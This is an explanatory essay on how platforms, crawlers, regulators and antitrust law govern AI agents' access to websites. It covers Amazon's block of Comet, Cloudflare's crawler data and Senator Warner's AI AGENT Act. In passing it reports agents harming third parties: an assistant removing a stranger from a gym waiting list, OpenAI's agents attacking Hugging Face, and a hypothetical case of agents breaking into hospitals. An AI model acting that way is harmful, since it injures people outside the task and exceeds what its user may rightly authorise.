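Penalties under Google's site reputation policy, its March 2024 rule against pages that exploit a well-known site's high ranking, are closer to what an operator might face. News publishers complained that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are ordinary ways to earn money, and that a manual action could remove a section from search almost overnight. The Commission opened an investigation under the DMA in November 2025, which Google called misguided (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*).

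On 28 August 2026 Google partly gave way, announcing that from 30 August these manual actions would not affect results shown in the European Economic Area. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* that Google may instead treat the section as separate from the rest of the site, so that it gradually ranks on its own. Casino reviews under a university's address, for example, would lose the benefit of the university's reputation and might rank about as low as they would have under a penalty. Google also added mediation for some site owners whose reconsideration requests fail.

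The Commission welcomed the change, said the old policy had "unfairly penalised publishers", and promised to monitor the new one, according to The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). This case is weaker evidence of self-interest than the July decision. Google might gain a little if companies that can't rent space on a newspaper's site buy search adverts instead, but that is only a possible motive, and the policy also protects readers. Publishers had complained for most of two years, but Google changed the policy only when it faced a possible fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

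Some of Google's decisions don't seem to be driven by self-interest. In January 2012 it lowered the ranking of Chrome's download page for at least 60 days after a marketing campaign paid bloggers who linked to it. Google also runs a certificate authority, so removing Entrust from Chrome's list of trusted authorities hurt a competitor. But Apple and Mozilla, which don't sell website certificates, set their own cut-offs for Entrust after reviewing much the same record.

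Amazon's policy on agents has less support of this kind. Walmart announced in October 2025 that customers would be able to buy its products through ChatGPT, so at least one large competitor expected an outside assistant to do it more good than harm. But Walmart had negotiated with OpenAI, whereas Amazon says Perplexity sent Comet onto its site against its wishes.

### The crawler that sites can't afford to block

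A gatekeeper's importance can also protect it from other companies' sanctions. Googlebot, Google's main crawler, collects pages for both search results and Google's AI answers. A publisher that blocks it to stay out of the AI answers also drops out of search, so very few do. *Google's AI advantage*, by Palmieri and Hufnagel of Cloudflare, reports that between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many sites used Cloudflare's tool to block other popular AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, as used it to block Googlebot and Microsoft's Bingbot. Over two months, Googlebot accessed about 1.8 times as many different pages as GPTBot and 167 times as many as PerplexityBot.

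In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to set rules for it. On 28 January 2026 the CMA proposed that Google should give publishers effective control over whether its AI features use their pages, without lowering the ranking of those that opt out. The CMA also considered making Google split its crawler by purpose, which it described as equally effective, but rejected the idea after Google argued that a split would be too onerous.

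Cloudflare wants Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. Under the CMA's proposal, publishers would have to ask Google to leave their pages out of AI answers and trust it to comply. With separate crawlers, they could block the AI one themselves. This is a good argument, but separate crawlers would also help Cloudflare, which sells a tool for blocking them. The Guardian and the Daily Mail's owner support the change too. They don't sell blocking tools, but they would like AI companies to pay for their articles.

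The same problem could arise with agents. If Google sent Gemini's requests through Googlebot, a site couldn't block Gemini for breaking its rules without also disappearing from Google's search results. Cloudflare's proposed rule that each bot should have one declared purpose would prevent this. Palmieri and Hufnagel say that OpenAI and Anthropic already follow the rule.

### The case for letting agents in

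One way to limit a self-interested gatekeeper is to reduce its discretion. Pattison and colleagues want the law to presume that a user's agent may enter, and they base this presumption on principles of delegation, transparency and proportional restriction.

Delegation means that an authenticated agent should normally be able to do for its user whatever the user is entitled to do on a site. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to someone who makes medical decisions for a patient, since blocking that person blocks the patient's authority. They also compare it to a browser, which a site shouldn't choose for its visitors.

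One objection is that sites can already stop people from lending an account to a friend. The paper argues that the friend gets something they would otherwise have had to pay for, whereas an agent isn't a potential customer and gains nothing for itself. This is true of the software, but its operator may earn subscription fees and learn from the pages the agent reads. The paper partly addresses this by treating an agent that gathers training data for its developer as exceeding the user's authority.

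Transparency would require platforms to disclose which agents they block and why, and agents to identify themselves and the people they act for. Where a person could visit anonymously, an agent would only have to show that someone had authorised it. Pattison and colleagues think the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, could already act against some secret blocking. For example, a platform that sells a subscription as unrestricted access while secretly slowing its subscribers' agents may be deceiving those subscribers. But recent court defeats make it unlikely that the FTC could create a general right of access by itself.

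The third principle, proportional restriction, requires evidence of a concrete risk, which can come from real incidents or from safety tests that show how an agent could do harm. Server load, fraud and other people's privacy are legitimate reasons to restrict agents. In exceptional cases, so is limiting a support group to humans. Locking in users' data and protecting a platform's own agent are not legitimate reasons.

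Under these principles, Amazon could limit how fast Comet loads pages and require it to identify itself, but it couldn't block Comet to protect Alexa. In practice, Amazon would cite security as its reason for blocking Comet, so someone would have to judge whether that was the real reason.

### The case for refusing them

Platforms first argue that a shop owns its servers and can usually choose whom it deals with. Pattison and colleagues concede that American antitrust law mostly supports this. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that a company generally has no duty to help its competitors. The argument is strong for a small shop whose customers can easily go elsewhere, but weaker for a platform that tens of millions of people depend on, especially if the agent is only fetching the user's own order history.

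Cost is a more practical objection. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. Suppose 1,000 shoppers load 10 pages each, and 50 of them switch to agents that load 200 pages each:

950 × 10 + 50 × 200 = 19,500 pages, up from 10,000

Traffic almost doubles even though only 5 per cent of shoppers use an agent. The extra traffic is a good reason for a rate limit or a fee, but not for a ban, unless the agents hide their identity and the site can't tell whom to charge.

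Fraud is a strong reason to restrict agents from making purchases, changing passwords and transferring money, but a poor reason to stop them from reading product prices. When an agent acts for a user, a site loses clues such as typing speed that help it notice a thief. Safety arguments are strongest where other people's information is involved. For example, someone who lets an agent read their private messages also exposes what their friends wrote, without the friends' consent.

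Advertising is the hardest case. Pattison and colleagues argue that the law lets people use ad blockers, and that an agent that ignores adverts is no different. But websites can survive ad blockers partly because many visitors don't use them. If most visitors came through agents, a news site could lose nearly all its advertising income. Pattison and colleagues suggest that agents could make small payments for what they read, which seems better than a ban or free access.

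### Access for certified agents

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models the dispute as a problem of investment. A user, an operator and a platform each spend money or effort before they know what the others will demand, then divide the gains according to how much each adds. Whoever decides whether the agent may use the account has a stronger bargaining position.

Suppose, to use simpler figures than the model's, that an operator could adapt its agent to a marketplace for $2 million, and that this would be worth $3 million to the operator and its users. If the marketplace controls access, it can wait until the operator has spent the money, threaten to block the agent and demand half the gains:

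$3 million ÷ 2 − $2 million = −$0.5 million

The operator expects this and never builds a product that would have been worth $1 million more than it cost, a problem economists call hold-up.

Giving users full control removes the hold-up, but operators may then skip safeguards that mainly protect other people. If a $100,000 safeguard would prevent $500,000 of harm to others, but the operator would bear only $50,000 of that cost, the operator has no financial reason to add it.

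Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation, in which an agent gets protected access if it can show that the user authorised it and can revoke that authority, and that it keeps records, respects rate limits and takes only the data it needs. The platform can still refuse other agents. In their simulations this wasted less value than full control by either side, but they describe the simulations as illustrations, not estimates of any real dispute. They accept that platform control may be better where privacy or the security of the system matters most. A shopping site and a social network could therefore reasonably have different rules.

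The result also depends on the certifier. If a certificate is easy to get and proves little, platforms will face nearly the same risks as under user control. If the certifier is slow or expensive, new operators will be shut out much as they are now. If Google or Cloudflare issued the certificates, the conflict of interest would return.

### Senator Warner's bill

A draft bill published on 29 June 2026 by Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, would write a version of certified delegation into American law. Goodman (2026) explains in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* that the bill is attractive because agents give platforms a chance to control what people do online, while independent agents could help people find better deals and avoid manipulative designs. The Office of Senator Mark Warner announced the draft in *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation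 to Create Innovative Market* (2026) and warned that dominant platforms could restrict competing agents or steer users towards their own products.

The Office of Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would cover online services with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. Users of these services could appoint an agent to shop, post or change account settings "on the same terms as a user". Each service would have to maintain an interface for these agents on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and give competitors' agents access equivalent to its own agent's. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* names Amazon and Google as platforms the bill would cover.

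Operators would first have to register with the FTC, which could later remove them for breaking their duties. A platform could refuse an agent if its operator hadn't registered, if the user had withdrawn consent, or if the agent "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity". It could also set security standards and charge for heavy use, as long as the charge was proportionate to its costs and risks.

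A platform that refused an agent on security grounds would have to tell the operator why and send the FTC a report, which would become public without confidential details. The operator would then have 14 days to fix the problem, a provisional figure in the draft, and the platform could keep the agent out during that time. On appeal, the FTC could restore access if it found the refusal arbitrary or unsupported by the information the platform submitted. This is much more than an operator can demand from a reverse proxy today, and the public reports would make it easier to see whether a platform mostly refuses its competitors.

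The draft protects users better than it protects everyone else. An agent mustn't harm its user, profit at the user's expense or go against the user's reasonable expectations. It must also act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, but its listed duties don't mention strangers. The assistant that removed someone from a gym's waiting list did so to get its user a place. A lawyer could argue that a prudent person wouldn't have done that, but a duty to avoid foreseeable harm to other people would clearly forbid it.

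The draft also has a gap around local agents. It counts someone who runs an agent only for themselves as a provider, so a person using OpenClaw at home would have to register with the FTC before using the official interface. Many people would probably let the agent use their browser instead. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser, which is how Comet works. The bill also doesn't say who pays when an authorised agent makes a mistake.

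Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July as part of a larger package, which his office set out in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), shows that the bill was numbered S. 5051 and sent to the Senate commerce committee, where it was still pending when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote about it later that month.

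Some senators have since focused on punishing harm instead of guaranteeing access. At a hearing on 30 September, the Republican Josh Hawley promised a bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). That put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

### When governments ask for a block

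Officials have interests too, and a gatekeeper can sometimes give them a result that the law wouldn't let them order.

Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to end adult advertising online. He had sued the classified advertising site Craigslist over it and lost. In 2015 he wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official letterhead, asking them to block their cards from a similar site, Backpage, and citing the federal money laundering law. Both companies withdrew within days. In *Backpage v. Dart*, a federal appeals court ordered him to stop. Judge Richard Posner wrote that Dart was free to denounce Backpage but not to threaten the companies that did business with it. In 2018 federal agents seized the site after a criminal investigation, and its owners had a chance to defend themselves in court.

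In Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, the Justice Department investigated banks and payment processors that served merchants suspected of fraud. Some of this was ordinary law enforcement, as when one bank paid $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored signs of fraud by a processor's customers. But a banking regulator had published a list of business types it linked to higher risk, including legal ones such as ammunition sellers and payday lenders, and businesses of these types complained that banks were dropping them. The regulator withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department ended the operation in 2017. A bank that had to guess what the authorities wanted had good reason to refuse too many customers, much as in the case of the adult games on Steam.

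The leading Supreme Court decision is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, said that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that this would be unconstitutional if true. Officials may try to persuade a company to drop someone whose views they dislike, but they may not coerce it. To tell the two apart, courts consider the official's tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the company, whether the company took the request as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. In 2025 a lower court held that Vullo was still immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

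Apple's removal of ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, shows how hard the line can be to apply. Apple took the app out of the App Store on 2 October 2025, and Attorney General Pam Bondi said her department had demanded this. Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks. The app's developer, Joshua Aaron, sued federal officials that December. His case is helped by Bondi's description of the request as a demand and by her department's power to sue Apple. But a demand isn't always a threat, and Apple may have believed the safety warning. Three months after removing ICEBlock, Apple kept X and Grok in its store when three senators asked for their removal, though individual senators have much less power over Apple than the Justice Department does.

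If the FBI gives Cloudflare logs showing that an operator's agents are breaking into hospitals and asks it to block the agents, the request is persuasion as long as Cloudflare can examine the evidence and refuse. The constitutional rule in these cases also protects speech, so it doesn't cover breaking into a hospital. If an official asks app stores to drop an assistant because of its answers about an election, and mentions an open investigation into the stores, the request looks very much like coercion.

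A case would be harder to judge if an assistant criticised the government and its agents also overloaded websites, because an official would then have a respectable reason to ask for a block. The best check is whether the gatekeeper treats other operators the same way on the same evidence. An operator that sues would also have to show that the official caused the block. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a case about government pressure on social networks because the plaintiffs couldn't connect the restrictions they complained of to particular officials.

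Gatekeepers could make such cases much easier to judge by requiring governments to put requests in writing, holding those requests to the same standard of evidence as a website's complaint, and telling the agent's operator about them unless a court forbids it.

### Can competitors share a list of banned agents?

American antitrust law usually allows Amazon to refuse Comet on its own. But the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Amazon, Walmart and Target agreed to refuse Comet together, they would risk forming a group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone.

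A boycott may be illegal even if its organizers mean well and follow fair procedures. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), makers of women's clothes agreed not to supply shops that sold cheap copies of their designs. Their guild inspected shops, ran tribunals with a right of appeal to decide whether a dress was a copy, and circulated the names of shops that wouldn't cooperate. The Supreme Court held that the scheme was illegal, and would have been illegal even if every state had banned copying, because the guild had no right to set up its own system of justice. A careful blocklist of AI agents might work in much the same way as the guild's scheme.

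Sharing information is much safer. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), companies had told each other about customers who exploited a fixed price by ordering more cement than a job needed. The court allowed this because the companies were protecting themselves from fraud and hadn't agreed on what to do with the information. Later decisions made the law on boycotts more flexible. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a court generally considers whether the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. A list used by most large websites could easily meet that description.

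The safest list would therefore record what each agent did and let each site decide how to respond. Companies that sell competing agents shouldn't decide which agents go on it, and an agreement to block every agent listed would carry a serious antitrust risk. In 2014 the American antitrust agencies said properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 law exempted some of this sharing from antitrust rules, but Congress let the law lapse in 2025 and then revived it only temporarily. Neither the agencies' statement nor the law clearly covers sharing information about an agent that only breaks a shop's terms.

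Companies may still be nervous after a lawsuit that the Associated Press reported in September 2026. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said safety work needn't wait for one.

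The alleged agreement to slow development would affect every customer by delaying better products, whereas a list of banned agents affects operators accused of particular misconduct. An excluded operator might have a stronger claim in one respect, because it could point to a specific refusal and the sales it lost. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so even a small risk of liability may discourage companies from sharing evidence.

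In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers on whether AI companies need an exemption from antitrust law. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An operator could use Warner's draft to challenge a single platform's refusal before the FTC. The draft leaves antitrust law unchanged, so it would not protect platforms that agreed with each other to refuse an operator.
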